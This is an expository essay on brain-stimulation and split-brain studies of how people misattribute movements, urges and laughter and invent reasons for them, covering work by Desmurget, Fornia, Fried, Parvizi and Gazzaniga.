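Desmurget told reporters that the stronger current may have set off the brain's simulation of how the movement would unfold. Normally, signals from the body would quickly show that nothing had moved. Carota, Desmurget and Sirigu (2010) estimate in *Forward Modeling Mediates Motor Awareness* that if someone secretly blocked a person's hand, she would believe it was moving for about 70 milliseconds before these signals corrected her. The French patients' belief lasted longer, since they had time to describe it. Their arms were healthy and presumably still sending signals, so the explanation works only if the correction also failed. Desmurget suggests that it failed because stimulating the parietal cortex alone does not involve the premotor cortex, so there is no error signal. This is plausible, but muscle recordings cannot test it.

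### Doubts about the parietal result

The most specific criticism concerns disease. *Illusory Sensation of Movement Induced by Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation* (2010) points out that one parietal patient had a tumour close to the stimulated site, and that the cortex there may have reorganised itself around it. In the other patients the tumour was far from the electrode, as Strickland also reports, so this objection weakens one case out of three. (The 2010 paper speaks of four parietal patients, not three.)

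The same paper describes magnetic stimulation over the parietal cortex that produced no feeling of movement. The experiments differ too much for this to count as a failed replication. The coil was nearer the midline than the electrode had been in most of Desmurget's patients, each burst lasted half a second rather than the four seconds used in the operating theatre, and the researchers were studying felt movement rather than the wish to move. More awkwardly, the coil did produce a feeling of movement over the primary motor cortex and the upper premotor cortex. The Yale patients also felt movement during stimulation of the supplementary motor area, so the parietal cortex no longer looks like the only place where current can create the impression of moving.

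A greater worry is that the wish to move seems to be absent from a large series of patients. A table by Dary and colleagues includes 274 epilepsy patients whose parietal cortex Balestrini and colleagues explored in 2015. Sixteen had some disturbance of the bodily self, such as a hand that felt swollen, but the table lists no change in agency. If parietal stimulation usually caused a wish to move, a few of the 274 should have reported one. Perhaps some felt it and nobody asked, or perhaps the electrodes seldom sat on the right spot, since doctors placed them to find seizures. But the effect is probably much less common than a reader of the 2009 paper would guess.

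Stimulating the parietal cortex does not always make people want to move. In *Selective Inhibition of Volitional Hand Movements* (2018), Desmurget, Richard and other members of the same French group stimulated a different part of it, higher up and towards the back, while patients were moving their hands. The current stopped the movement, and the patients knew they could not move. Depending on the site, stimulating the parietal lobe can therefore make patients wrongly believe they have moved or leave them correctly aware that they cannot.

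### Movements that patients missed

In the 2009 study, current applied to the premotor cortex of four patients moved their mouths or the limbs on the side opposite the stimulation, but they firmly denied having moved. One man bent his left wrist, fingers and elbow and rotated his forearm. When the surgeons asked whether he had felt anything, he said no. Stronger current produced larger movements, and National Geographic reports that the patients still noticed nothing.

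Penfield's patients noticed their movements but denied making them. The French premotor patients denied that any movement had occurred, so they had nothing to explain. Desmurget's colleague Angela Sirigu concluded from the contrast between the two areas that "we need intention to be aware of what we are doing".

In *Direct electrical stimulation of the premotor cortex shuts down awareness* (2020), Fornia, Puglisi and colleagues in Milan instead used stimulation to stop a movement that patients were trying to make. They studied 12 people during surgery for slow-growing tumours in the left half of the brain. Each patient held a small cylindrical handle between thumb and forefinger and turned it repeatedly in a steady rhythm, without being able to see the hand. Eight of them also reported on the movement as they went, saying "OK" for each normal turn and "STOP" when something went wrong.

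The surgeon then applied a current of 2 to 4.5 mA to the premotor cortex in four of the eight patients and to the somatosensory cortex in the other four. The hand stopped completely at 27 of the 47 sites tested across the study, and recordings from the hand muscles confirmed this. During somatosensory stimulation, the patients said "STOP" in all ten of these trials. During premotor stimulation, they said "OK" in eight of nine, while the hand was motionless on the handle. The team excluded four other premotor trials in which the current also disturbed speech.

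Two findings suggest that the premotor patients were not simply unable to stop saying "OK". Fornia and colleagues had tested the same sites while patients counted and named pictures, and they saw no sign of involuntary word repetition. They also had four more patients turn the handle in silence, and asked them right after the premotor stimulation ended whether they had done the task correctly. In all four trials where the hand had stopped, the patient said yes.

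The lack of catch trials during stimulation is a harder problem to resolve. Just before stimulation began, a neuropsychologist jammed the handle without warning, and every patient reported it correctly, so they could detect a stoppage when no current was flowing. Jamming the handle again while the surgeon stimulated a harmless spot would have shown whether patients kept checking their hands once they were busy with everything else in the operating theatre, but nobody did this. The comparison with the somatosensory group partly addresses the problem, since those patients were just as busy and answered correctly. However, they were different people, because no patient had both areas exposed. Current in the somatosensory cortex can also make the hand tingle, which might have warned them that something was wrong. The result rests on 13 premotor trials in eight patients, and Fornia and colleagues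 say it needs repeating in more people.

They compare the effect to a disorder that sometimes follows a stroke, in which a person with a paralysed arm insists that she is moving it. Such patients may know more than they say. Some open a bottle by gripping it between their legs, as someone with one working arm would, while maintaining that both arms are fine. The handle task records only what patients say, so a patient who said "OK" may also have had some awareness that the hand had stopped.

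The Milan result bears on the 2009 study because Desmurget and colleagues' contrast had suggested that the premotor cortex moves the body but takes no part in conscious monitoring. Fornia and colleagues offer two other explanations for why the French patients did not notice their own movements. The patients may have had no intention to move, so the brain made no prediction to compare with what the arm did (the comparator account again). Or the premotor cortex may do the monitoring, and the current may have disabled it while moving the arm.

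The first reading conflicts with cases described earlier. Penfield's patients had no intention to move their hands, yet they noticed the movement and blamed him for it. Delgado's man felt his fist close despite his efforts to stop it. People also readily notice when someone else moves their arm. An absent intention may help to explain why a movement goes unnoticed, but it cannot be sufficient. The second reading fits both the denials in France and the false "OK" in Milan, but it is weaker on anatomy, because the two teams were probably not stimulating quite the same tissue. The French sites produced movement in a patient at rest, while the Milan sites produced none and only stopped a movement already under way.

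### An urge, a wish and a belief

What patients believe about their movements can fail to match what they want to do or what their muscles do. Together, the reports cover most of the possible combinations of wanting to move, believing one has moved, and actually moving.

| Study and area stimulated | What the body did | Wish or urge | What patients believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fried and colleagues: supplementary motor area, urge sites | Nothing, or a slight movement | An urge, or a sense that a movement was coming | No false belief recorded |
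| Fried and colleagues: supplementary motor area, felt-movement sites | No visible movement | None recorded | The limb was moving |
| Desmurget and colleagues: parietal, weaker current | Nothing | A desire to move | At least one said he had not moved |
| Desmurget and colleagues: parietal, stronger current | Nothing | Unclear | They had moved |
| Desmurget and colleagues: premotor | Mouth or limb moved | None reported | They had not moved |
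| Fornia and colleagues: premotor | Hand stopped | Trying to turn the handle | The hand was still turning |
| Fornia and colleagues: somatosensory | Hand stopped | Trying to turn the handle | The hand had stopped |

The man who wanted to roll his tongue is the clearest single case of an urge without a false belief about moving. He reported the desire and correctly denied the movement in the same answer. The Milan patients had the same intention whichever area the surgeon stimulated, but their beliefs about whether they had moved differed by area. A false belief about moving is therefore a separate effect, and it would be a mistake to count it as a strong urge.

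The distinction between an urge that a patient merely notices and a wish that she regards as her own is much less certain. Commentators often attribute the first to the Yale patients and the second to the French parietal patients. National Geographic, for instance, contrasts an urge that seemed to overrule the patients with a desire that came from within. The patients' reported words give this some support, since "I had a desire" attributes the desire to the speaker, while "urge to move right arm" leaves out whose urge it is. But the Yale phrases appear in a table of results and may be shortened versions of what patients said, and the French remarks reached English readers in translation. The man who said it "felt like" he wanted to move his foot was also hedging. Wording from a handful of patients cannot settle whether the two groups' experiences differed in this way. Haggard, in the commentary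 that Jarrett quotes, left open how the frontal experience differs from the parietal one.

Even the false beliefs differ in whether the patient claims to have acted. The patient who said "I moved my mouth" claimed an action, while the man who said "My hand, my hand moved" reported only a movement and could have added that either he or the surgeon caused it. The usual summary, that parietal patients believed they had performed the movements, doesn't distinguish between these remarks.

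Patients can report whether a movement seemed to be their own. Halgren and colleagues (1978), whose cases Dary and colleagues review, recorded that patients attributed movements to an outside agent during stimulation deep in the temporal lobe. To learn this about the urges of the Yale and French patients, the researchers would have had to follow "I had a desire to move" by asking whether the desire seemed like the patient's own ordinary wish or like something that had come over him. They would have needed to word the question neutrally and include sham trials. Asking why he wanted to move would also have been informative. The recorded remarks from these patients include no reasons, and one patient said he was not sure how to explain it.

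## Stimulated actions and feelings that patients explain as their own

The Yale and French patients gave no reason for the urge in any of their recorded remarks. Delgado describes a patient who gave a reason every time, in the same book where he describes the man whose fist he closed.

The electrode was in the front part of the internal capsule, a band of fibres that connects the cortex with deeper brain structures. Current there turned the patient's head and slowly moved the body to one side or the other, in a smooth sequence that looked like someone searching for something. Delgado stimulated the site six times on two days, with similar results, and the patient considered the movements spontaneous. When asked "What are you doing?", the patient said at different times that the reason was searching for slippers, having heard a noise, feeling restless or having looked under the bed.

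If the current alone moved the patient, some of these answers are confabulations, much like the reasons split-brain patients give for acts whose cause they cannot know. The psychologist Daniel Wegner later used the case to support his view that people infer whether they caused an action. The four answers are not equally good evidence. "I was looking under the bed" describes what the movement looked like and gives no cause. "I am restless" may have been true, since current can produce feelings and restless people turn about. Only the slippers and the noise are specific reasons, and Delgado does not say whether the slippers were missing or whether anyone else heard a noise.

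Delgado could not tell whether the patient was justifying a movement afterwards or whether the current had caused a hallucination that made the patient look around. If it was a hallucination, "I heard a noise" would correctly explain why the patient turned, and the patient would be wrong only about where the noise came from. But one hallucination can't explain all four answers, because hearing a noise is no reason to look for slippers. The current would have had to produce different experiences on different occasions. It seems simpler to suppose that it produced the same thing each time, either the movement or a vague urge to search, and that the patient supplied the reason.

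The question implied that the patient was doing something, which may have encouraged an answer in those terms. But the patient could still have said "I didn't do that," as Penfield's patients told him when stimulation moved their hands.

Delgado reports all of this in one paragraph, which leaves out the patient's illness, the strength of the current and whether the patient could tell when it was on. He mentions no sham trials, and he quotes four answers from six stimulations. The case is good evidence that a person can mistake an organised movement caused by a current for their own action. It doesn't show how often this happens, and Delgado knew of very few clinical reports of evoked movements this elaborate. He mentions that stimulating the temporal lobe has made patients fumble with the surgical drapes or try to get off the operating table, but those patients usually did not remember doing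 it, so they had nothing to explain.

### Laughter with a different reason each time

Laughter is a better test because several teams have evoked it and people normally laugh at something. Researchers can ask the patient what was funny and then check whether that could have caused the laughter.

*Electric current stimulates laughter* (Fried, Wilson and colleagues, 1998) describes AK, a 16-year-old girl whose doctors were preparing her for epilepsy surgery. According to *The secrets of mirth control* (Singh, 1999), the team stimulated 85 sites. In one area the size of a postage stamp, near the top of the left frontal lobe, the current made her smile, and stronger currents made her giggle and then laugh loudly. She also felt amused. Each time, Itzhak Fried, who had also led the Yale study of urges, asked what was making her laugh. She named whatever she happened to be looking at. "You guys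 are just so funny, standing around like that," she told the team.

AK's explanations are easier to check than those of Delgado's patient. The surgeons had presumably been there for some time without making her laugh. Her reasons also changed with whatever was in view, while the laughter depended on the current. So the things she named probably didn't set off the laughter, though they may have helped to keep it going.

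If the current made her feel amused, the surgeons may still have seemed funny to her, and she was wrong only about why. In 1993, Arroyo and colleagues described two patients who said, during stimulation of the underside of the temporal lobe, that everything was funny and that the significance of things had changed. A person in that state who says the surgeons are funny is honestly describing how they seem to her.

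AK was also less sure of her explanation than most retellings suggest. In a BBC film of the stimulation, she said that it was strange to have to laugh: "It was not funny, but it was funny because I was laughing." By this account, she noticed the laughter first and became amused because of it. Amusement doesn't always follow laughter. At some currents, a patient of Satow and colleagues (2003) felt amused without laughing, and at others the patient felt amused and then laughed. But AK's remark shows that, at least at some point, she could separate her laughter from anything in the room. If she believed that it was funny because she was laughing, it is hard to say she also sincerely believed that the surgeons had caused the laughter.

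### A patient who could not say what was funny

*Mirth and laughter elicited during brain stimulation* (Fernández-Baca Vaca, Lüders and colleagues, 2011) describes a 55-year-old woman with an electrode in the lower part of the left frontal lobe, next to an area that most people need for speech. Stimulation at 6 mA made her laugh. This happened six times over two sessions on different days, and she did not know that the team was stimulating the same contact again. The recording showed no afterdischarges. The laugh was her usual one, and it sometimes made the doctors and technicians laugh too.

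She could not identify anything funny when the team asked. She said it was "as if somebody was joking with me about something".

Although the older woman, the Cleveland patient, admitted that she had no reason for laughing, some of her remarks resembled the causes AK invented. After the current stopped, she made comments such as "you guys are making me laugh", which is nearly what AK said. She may have meant that the doctors were amusing, or equally that they were making her laugh with their electrode, which would be true and close to what Penfield's patients said. On other occasions she said "something was making me laugh", attributing the laughter to an unknown cause, and "that was really funny", as if she were reacting to a joke. All of these remarks came from one woman, stimulated through one contact at one current, so the site of stimulation cannot be the only thing that determines how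 a patient explains the effect.

Timing might explain why only AK named a cause. The Cleveland patient commented after the current was off, when whatever had seemed funny would have looked ordinary again, while AK seems to have answered as she was still laughing. The questions may also have differed. "What is making you laugh?" implies that there is something to name, and a 16-year-old surrounded by surgeons may feel that she ought to name it. The Cleveland team does not give the wording of its question.

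The older woman could not explain her amusement, even though she was facing a room full of people, some of them laughing, and could easily have said that their laughter amused her. Evidently, seeing a plausible cause is not enough to make a patient believe in it.

Two patients are too few to show which of these differences mattered. A team could find out by stimulating the same site several times, sometimes with the patient's eyes closed and sometimes with a dull object in front of her, and asking "Do you know why you laughed?", which allows the answer "no". If she said the dull object made her laugh while the current was on, but withdrew the explanation a minute after it stopped, that would suggest the current changed how things looked to her. If she still defended the explanation then, she would be confabulating in a stronger sense.

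*Laughter with mirth elicited by stimulation of the right mesial frontal region* (Haykal, Abbas and colleagues, 2016) describes a third patient, a 37-year-old man who was stimulated on the inner surface of the right frontal lobe, in front of the supplementary motor area. At 7 mA and above, he reliably laughed and felt amused. He described feeling as if he were making fun of other people, or as if he wanted to tell "the best joke this summer". His amusement may have been similar to that of the woman in Cleveland, but he felt that he was the one joking, while she felt that someone was joking with her.

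Both patients said "as if" to describe what the feeling resembled, and neither seems to have believed that anyone had told a joke. AK's remark about the surgeons has no such qualification. This is probably the clearest difference in these cases between inventing a cause and admitting that one doesn't know it. A patient can describe a vivid scene to convey a feeling without claiming that the scene caused it, and a listener who drops the "as if" will mistake the comparison for a confabulation.

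### Laughter without amusement

Some stimulation produces only the movements of laughter. *Contralateral smile and laughter, but no mirth, induced by electrical stimulation* (Sperli, Spinelli and colleagues, 2006) describes a patient in whom current in the right cingulate cortex raised the opposite side of the mouth. As the team increased the current, the smile spread to both sides. The patient also laughed, but without feeling amused. Schmitt and colleagues reported laughter without amusement in the same year, after stimulating another patient's right supplementary motor area.

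A smile that begins on one side of the face is more like the hand movements that Penfield evoked than like a reaction to a joke. Someone who laughs without amusement can tell that the laugh is odd, because the usual feeling is missing. A patient who feels amused while laughing has less reason to suspect an outside cause, because the feeling matches the laugh. That would explain why AK looked for something funny, though the Cleveland patient also felt amused and still said that "something" was making her laugh.

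Fernández-Baca Vaca and colleagues note that brain stimulation very rarely produces amusement and laughter, compared with how often it affects language or stops a movement. In two series from the 1990s, 2 of 75 patients and 2 of 106 smiled or laughed. Most accounts of evoked laughter therefore describe single patients, and teams are more likely to publish a case if the patient says something memorable.

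The reports also disagree about which half of the brain produces amusement. Earlier cases had suggested that it comes from the half that is dominant for language, usually the left, and that the right produces laughter without amusement. The man who wanted to tell a joke felt amused during stimulation on the right, so that rule does not hold for everyone.

### "Push harder, push harder"

Parvizi, Rangarajan and colleagues (2013), in *The will to persevere induced by electrical stimulation*, evoked something closer to a motive by stimulating the anterior midcingulate cortex, a region towards the front of the brain's inner surface, in two men with epilepsy. Yong (2013) gives both men's accounts in *Electric Brain Stimulation Triggers Eye-of-the-Tiger Effect*. The first felt his chest tighten and his heart speed up. He said it felt "like I was riding into a storm", with a hill still to get across,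 and compared it to having to keep driving with a flat tyre. When Parvizi asked whether the feeling was negative or positive, he called it "more of a positive thing like: push harder, push harder, push harder".

The second man felt a shakiness in his neck and a stronger heartbeat. He was worried that something bad was about to happen and felt he had to fight his way through it.

Both men had this mixture of foreboding and determination every time the current reached that region, and neither had it on sham trials. According to Parvizi, stimulation five millimetres away did not produce it either. These results make it very likely that the current caused the feeling.

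These cases do not show that the current produced determination directly. The current also affected the men's hearts and breathing muscles, or at least how their chests felt, and people often interpret a racing heart according to their situation. A man waiting in hospital for doctors to find the source of his seizures faces an ordeal, so if his heart starts to pound for no obvious reason, he might well feel that he is bracing himself for a challenge. In a dark street, the same heartbeat might have felt like fear. On this view, the will to persevere came from how the men interpreted the bodily change that the current caused.

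Neither control can rule this out, because a sham trial does not make the heart race and, as far as the published accounts show, neither did stimulating the site five millimetres away. A more useful control would be a site, or a drug, that raised the heart rate by the same amount without acting on the midcingulate cortex. If patients then reported only a pounding heart, the feeling of determination would need another explanation. It would also help to know whether the feeling came before or after the heart sped up.

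Later results from the same laboratory give the objection a little support. Lyu and colleagues found that the part of the cingulate roughly corresponding to this region was unusually responsive: stimulation produced some report at 71% of left-sided sites and 58% of right-sided ones. But stimulating the midcingulate region mostly produced simple sensations in the body. Across the whole study, 103 of 660 sites gave a clear sensation or movement in one part of the body, and 84 gave something more complex. The complex group includes the feeling of foreboding and determination, but also experiences as different as floating in space. Lyu and colleagues do not say how many patients besides the original two felt determined. Their data include those two patients, so the 2026 study is not an independent replication of the 2013 result.

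In *Inside a Brain Circuit, the Will to Press On* (Quanta Magazine, 2013), William Seeley, who studies brain networks in San Francisco, said the patients' language matched his view that the region detects and responds to important challenges. He took no part in the experiment, but he and Michael Greicius, who did, had first described the network involved. Greicius thinks the network prepares the body whenever there is a challenge. If he is right, the racing heart and the readiness to act normally occur together, and the question of which one the current produced may have no clear answer.

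Strong (2014), in *Can free will be modulated through electrical stimulation?*, objects that many of the interview questions were leading and that the interviewer seems also to have run the stimulation. Parvizi told Yong that the second patient had reminded him of the first. The first man had described driving towards a storm, and when the interviewer asked the second about driving too, he laughed and said, "I don't get to drive."

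He rejected the one suggestion that is easy to identify, which makes the rest of his account more credible. Still, the word "determination" came partly from the researchers. The first patient described the storm with little prompting, but he talked about pushing harder in reply to a question that offered him two options.

Neither man invented a cause, but they were not asked why they felt determined. The first presented the storm as a comparison, as the woman in Cleveland did with the joke. Both men seem to have accepted the determination as their own. They said that there was something they had to get through, not that something was trying to make them persevere. The Sydney patients, by contrast, said that a hand wanted to move.

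### Reports when no current flowed

If suggestion produced these reports, sham trials should produce them too. In data spanning 18 years, Lyu and colleagues found only 3 such reports in 1,837 sham trials.

The 1,837 trials in that figure may include some with real current. If all of them were shams, the 63 patients had an average of about 29 each. That seems high, because the average patient had only about ten sites tested and the team ran sham trials only when clinically feasible. An average of 2.8 trials per site, counting real and sham together, is much more plausible. The rate of false reports would then be higher than 3 in 1,837, but how much higher depends on how many trials were shams.

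An earlier Stanford study, *Fidelity of first-person reports following intracranial neuromodulation of the human brain* (Fox and Parvizi, 2021), gives a clearer count. Its 44 patients reported an effect in 11 of 159 sham trials (6.9%). They had an average of 3.6 sham trials each, and if the 63 patients in the later study had them at the same rate, three false reports would be a little over 1% of sham trials.

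The 6.9% rate is low, and Fox and Parvizi think even that overstates the problem. Thirty-three of the 44 patients made no false reports, and the other 11 made one each. Some of these reports probably reflected lingering effects of real stimulation. Two patients, for instance, smelled something while the current was on and reported a similar smell in the next sham trial. There was no sign that patients with lower IQ scores made more false reports, though only 32 had scores to compare. None of the 11 reports was complex, and none was an outright confabulation.

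One patient reported an urge to urinate during a sham trial. Fox and Parvizi suspect that the patient mistook an ordinary urge for an effect of the current. If so, this was the reverse of AK's mistake. Knowing that a doctor may be stimulating their brain can evidently lead patients to attribute too much to the doctor, and this may also influence them when they attribute an evoked movement to the surgeon.

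These results make it unlikely that suggestion alone produced the description of a storm on the far side of a hill, or six bouts of laughter. They are weaker evidence that suggestion didn't shape the details of what patients said. The Stanford team began with open questions such as "Did you notice anything?" and asked more only when an answer needed clarifying. A patient who notices nothing on a sham trial gets no follow-up questions, so sham trials rarely test the stage where a leading question could do the most harm. They also give the patient no laugh or movement to explain.

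### A bias in choosing a hand

Delgado's patient and AK gave reasons because somebody asked for them. In an experiment published in 1992, Brasil-Neto and colleagues gave healthy volunteers a choice that needs no reason. When a magnetic coil clicked, the volunteers had to extend either their left or right index finger, and they were supposed to choose only after hearing the click. The coil was over the motor cortex, over the prefrontal cortex further forward, or away from the head. When it was over the motor cortex, the volunteers more often chose the hand on the opposite side. They did not notice the bias, and the choice seemed to them to be their own.

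The bias appeared mainly when the finger moved within 200 milliseconds of the pulse. In slower responses, from 200 to 1,100 milliseconds, the pulse made no difference to which hand people chose. Two hundred milliseconds is very little time to hear a click, pick a hand and move it, so in the fast trials some volunteers had probably half-prepared a hand beforehand, despite their instructions. The pulse may then have given the hand opposite the magnet a head start. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the last stage of starting a movement than about choosing in general.

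The volunteers' failure to notice the pulse's influence is also understandable, because the pulse changed how often they chose a hand over many trials, and on any one trial they might have picked that hand anyway. To detect the influence, a volunteer would have had to count her choices and know what they would have been without the pulse. Delgado's patient had a much better chance of noticing, since the patient's head and body turned each time the current came on.

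Other studies have had mixed results. Ammon and Gandevia had reported a similar bias in 1990, using a different kind of coil. But when Sohn, Kaelin-Lang and Hallett tried to repeat the result in 2003, they found no reliable effect on which hand people chose. Hallett had also co-written the 1992 paper, so hostility to its claim probably doesn't explain the failure.

Oliveira and colleagues had more success in 2010 with a different brain area and a more natural task. Their volunteers reached for targets with whichever hand they liked, and a magnetic pulse over the left posterior parietal cortex made them use the left hand more often. The effect was strongest for targets they were about equally likely to reach for with either hand. A pulse can probably tip a choice that is already close to even, but the evidence that it does so through the motor cortex is weak. Oliveira and colleagues were studying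 how the brain selects a hand, so their result adds little to what is known about whether a biased choice feels free.

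## Invented reasons in split-brain patients

In split-brain patients, experimenters can compare the reason a patient gives for an action with the true one. Brain stimulation doesn't allow this comparison, because when a current turns a patient's head, there is no true reason for the patient to report. With a split-brain patient, an experimenter can give one half of the brain a reason to act, watch the patient act on it, and then ask a question that the patient can answer aloud only with the other half.

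### Reaching one half of the brain

People seem much the same after surgeons cut their corpus callosum. This puzzled Roger Sperry, a brain researcher at the California Institute of Technology, who began by studying cats and monkeys. LeDoux, Michel and Lau (2020) recount in *A little history goes a long way* that he cut both the animals' corpus callosum and their optic chiasm, where nerve fibres from the two eyes cross, so that each eye supplied only one half of the brain. An animal that had learned a task with one eye then had to learn it again with the other.

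Surgeons leave the optic chiasm intact in patients, so Michael Gazzaniga, then Sperry's graduate student, needed another way to send a picture to only one half of the brain. He relied on each half receiving what lies on the opposite side of the point a person is looking at. The patient stares at the middle of a screen while a picture appears on one side for about a quarter of a second, too briefly for the eyes to move and send it to the other half as well. Touch is similar, since feeling from the left hand goes mainly to the right half.

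Both halves of the brain hear a spoken question. So to question the right half alone, LeDoux, Wilson and Gazzaniga (1977), in *A Divided Mind*, said most of the question aloud and flashed the missing words on the left of the screen. The patient heard "Who blank?" and only the right half of his brain saw "are you".

In most people the left half of the brain controls speech. Split-brain patients can therefore name a picture shown on their right, but when it is on their left they say they saw nothing, even though they can point to a matching object with their left hand. For this reason researchers usually treat what a patient says as a report from the left half, though there are exceptions. Gazzaniga's *The Split Brain Revisited* (Scientific American, 1998) mentions a patient, J.W., who began to speak about pictures on his left 13 years after his operation.

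### The claw, the snow and the shovel

The best-known invented reason came from P.S., a right-handed boy whose surgeon cut his entire corpus callosum in January 1976. Gazzaniga and his student Joseph LeDoux showed him one picture on each side of a screen and asked him to choose the best match for each from a set of smaller pictures.

| | Left half of the brain | Right half of the brain |
|---|---|---|
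| Picture it received | A chicken's claw, on the right of the screen | A snow scene, on the left of the screen |
| Hand it controls | Right | Left |
| Picture that hand chose | A chicken | A shovel |
| Controls speech | Yes | No |

Both choices were sensible. Gazzaniga then asked the boy why his left hand was pointing to the shovel. He answered at once that the claw went with the chicken, and that "you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed".

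A retelling that swaps the hands or the pictures ruins the argument, because the half of the brain that speaks would then be the half that saw the snow. Smaller errors matter less, such as when the encyclopedia entry *Split brain* describes the patient choosing from a list of words. Gazzaniga's own Scientific American article is also slightly inconsistent. In the main text, four pictures lie in front of the patient, but in a boxed summary, each half of the brain sees its own four.

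The speaking half of the brain must have invented the answer, because it knew about the claw, the chicken and the hand on the shovel, but not the snow. A chicken shed connects the three things it knew about. But the right half, which chose the shovel, had not seen the claw, and the hand did not point to the shovel because people use shovels to clean out sheds. Even if the hand had landed on the shovel by luck, which would happen one time in four, the shed would still not have been the reason.

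We can be less sure that the boy was sincerely explaining his own choice. He was playing a matching game, so he may have heard "why" as a puzzle about how a shovel could fit, and answered it well. He didn't say "I chose it because" or mention who did the choosing. Gazzaniga took the answer as an explanation of the act, which is the natural reading, but a follow-up such as "Is that what you were thinking when you pointed?" would have made the case much stronger.

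### Standing up, walking and laughing on command

P.S. could read with both halves of his brain, so the researchers could also flash commands on the left of the screen. LeDoux, Michel and Lau report that he stood when the command was "stand up". When the experimenter asked aloud why, he said, "Oh, I needed to stretch." In Macmillan's *Our Divided Brain*, a textbook chapter that draws on Gazzaniga, a patient starts walking in response to the word "walk" and explains, "I'm going into the house to get a Coke." Gazzaniga also describes a patient who laughed at the command "laugh" and then said the researchers were funny. The girl AK told her surgeons something similar when a current made her laugh.

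Patients claim more in these answers than in the shovel answer. "I needed to stretch" is a clear case of self-attribution, since the patient presents the act as his own and supplies the wish behind it. These answers are also harder to prove false. The command explains why he stood when he did, but someone who has been sitting in front of a screen may well need to stretch, and he could have felt stiff for some time before the command.

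Standing and walking also take both legs. According to Gazzaniga's article, each half of the brain can move both upper arms but can control the fingers of only the opposite hand. So when the left hand picks out a shovel, that is fairly good evidence that the right half chose it. It is harder to tell which half made a patient get out of a chair. Perhaps the right half began the movement and the left half joined in after it had started. By then the patient may have formed a real intention to stretch, or to fetch a Coke, and been wrong only in thinking that the intention came before the movement. Knowing whether he did fetch a Coke would help test this explanation.

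Asking "Why did you do that?" may also have led patients to claim the act as their own, as with Delgado's patient who kept turning and explained it as looking for something.

### The interpreter

Gazzaniga attributed these answers to what he called the interpreter, a mechanism in the left half of the brain that looks for explanations of events, including the person's own behaviour. His argument has roughly four premises:

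1. After the operation, the half of the brain that controls speech does not have the other half's reasons for acting.
2. Patients nevertheless explain the other half's actions readily and sincerely, without saying that they don't know.
3. They make the explanation out of whatever the speaking half can see or remember.
4. The operation took away information but did not create the habit of explaining.

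He concludes that people with intact brains also have an interpreter. It explains actions it did not start, and its running story helps each person feel like one person rather than a collection of separate mechanisms.

The first premise, about what the speaking half knows, requires a complete cut. *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) describes a man, BT, whose surgeon had left about a centimetre of the corpus callosum at the back. Six years later he could name objects in either hand, and he passed every other test of communication between the two halves of the brain. Surgeons in 1976 had no MRI scans to check for such a remnant. But P.S. could not name any of the words that LeDoux, Wilson and Gazzaniga flashed to his right half during their questions, so any remnant the surgeon may have left did not carry words across.

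Information can also get from one half of the brain to the other without any connecting fibres. In what researchers call cross-cueing, one half may start a movement that the other half then sees or feels. Gazzaniga describes how he and Alan Kingstone nearly mistook something similar for communication inside the brain. They flashed "bow" to one half of a patient's brain and "arrow" to the other, and the patient drew a bow and arrow. But when the words were "sky" and "scraper", he drew a sky above a scraper instead of a tall building. Each half had drawn its own word in turn, and the two ideas came together only on the paper. P.S.'s two halves could have shared information in a similar way, because when he spelled out the right half's answers in Scrabble letters, the left hand did most of the spelling but the right hand sometimes helped.

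Cross-cueing cannot explain P.S.'s answer about the chicken shed, though. A useful cue from the right half of his brain would have been about snow, and he would then have given the true reason. If patients do pick up cues, they should invent fewer reasons.

Patients may also know more about the left of the screen than "I saw nothing" suggests. According to the review *Split-Brain* (2020), they can say whether and where a flash appeared anywhere in view, so they may have meant only that they couldn't tell what it was. P.S. may therefore have known that something had appeared on the left. He couldn't have known it was snow, but he had good grounds for saying "there was something over there that I couldn't make out", which would have been a better answer than the one he gave.

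Macmillan flatly denies that the walking patient says "I don't know", but a textbook from the same publisher, Macmillan Learning (2024), describes split-brain patients who come close to saying it. When a picture of a spoon appeared on the left, they could not say what they had seen, but they then picked out the spoon by feeling through a set of hidden objects with the left hand. When the experimenter said "Correct!", a patient might ask how he could have picked the right object when he didn't know what he had seen.

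The textbook offers this as a typical reply, so it may not be anyone's exact words. If it is accurate, the second premise is too strong. The spoon patient had just said that he didn't know what the picture was. He couldn't see the objects, and he had no second picture to make up a story from. The experimenter told him he was right and didn't ask him why. P.S. could see a claw, a chicken and a shovel, and was asked a question that called for a reason. Patients may explain when they have the materials for an explanation and admit ignorance when they don't. This would be a more modest theory than one in which the interpreter always produces an answer.

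Gazzaniga's article gives only one answer from one trial, so it doesn't show how often each happens. LeDoux, Michel and Lau write that P.S. "routinely" produced a story that made sense of what he had done, which suggests many trials, but they quote only his story about stretching.

The number of patients is also small, and the command tests only work with the few whose right half can read a command. Gazzaniga concedes that his first three patients were unusual in this respect and that most people's right half cannot manage even the most basic language. P.S. was even more unusual. LeDoux, Wilson and Gazzaniga knew of no other split-brain patient with so much language in the right half, and they presented him as evidence that this is possible, not that it is normal. When he was about two, he had severe convulsions that began in the left temporal region, which may be why language developed on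 both sides.

Bekir and colleagues report a newer case, though the evidence is limited. They asked TJ, a 52-year-old woman with a completely cut corpus callosum, to arrange coloured blocks to match a pattern. With her right hand she could not make even a two-by-two square and kept putting three blocks in a row. She said there was something wrong with her vision, but she then got five of six patterns right with her left hand. Bekir and colleagues suggest that the interpreter may have produced her explanation, but they call the observation anecdotal, and she attempted only two patterns with her right hand.

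But the speaking half of her brain controlled the hand that failed, so she was explaining her own difficulty, not an act that the other half had started. Her explanation also wasn't far wrong. The right half is usually better at arranging shapes, and the speaking half could no longer draw on it. Someone who looks at a simple pattern and suddenly can't reproduce it could reasonably call that a problem with her vision.

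**Where the reasons come from.** The third premise has the best support, at least in the recorded cases. The shed fits the claw, and the need to stretch fits a long session in a chair. Both explanations use only what the speaking half could have known. But these are the cases people retell, and an answer that made no sense would probably not have been included in a textbook.

Split-brain patients had epilepsy for years before their surgery, and many took part in tests for years afterwards, so it is unclear whether their habit of inventing reasons began with the operation. Myers (1984), in a California Institute of Technology thesis, argued that the patients tested were probably representative of the normal brain, because they had little other damage and had grown up with an intact corpus callosum. The thesis also lists the standard worries: the small number of patients, the differences between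 them, and the possible effects of long epilepsy. These worries apply to patients like P.S., who had seizures from the age of two.

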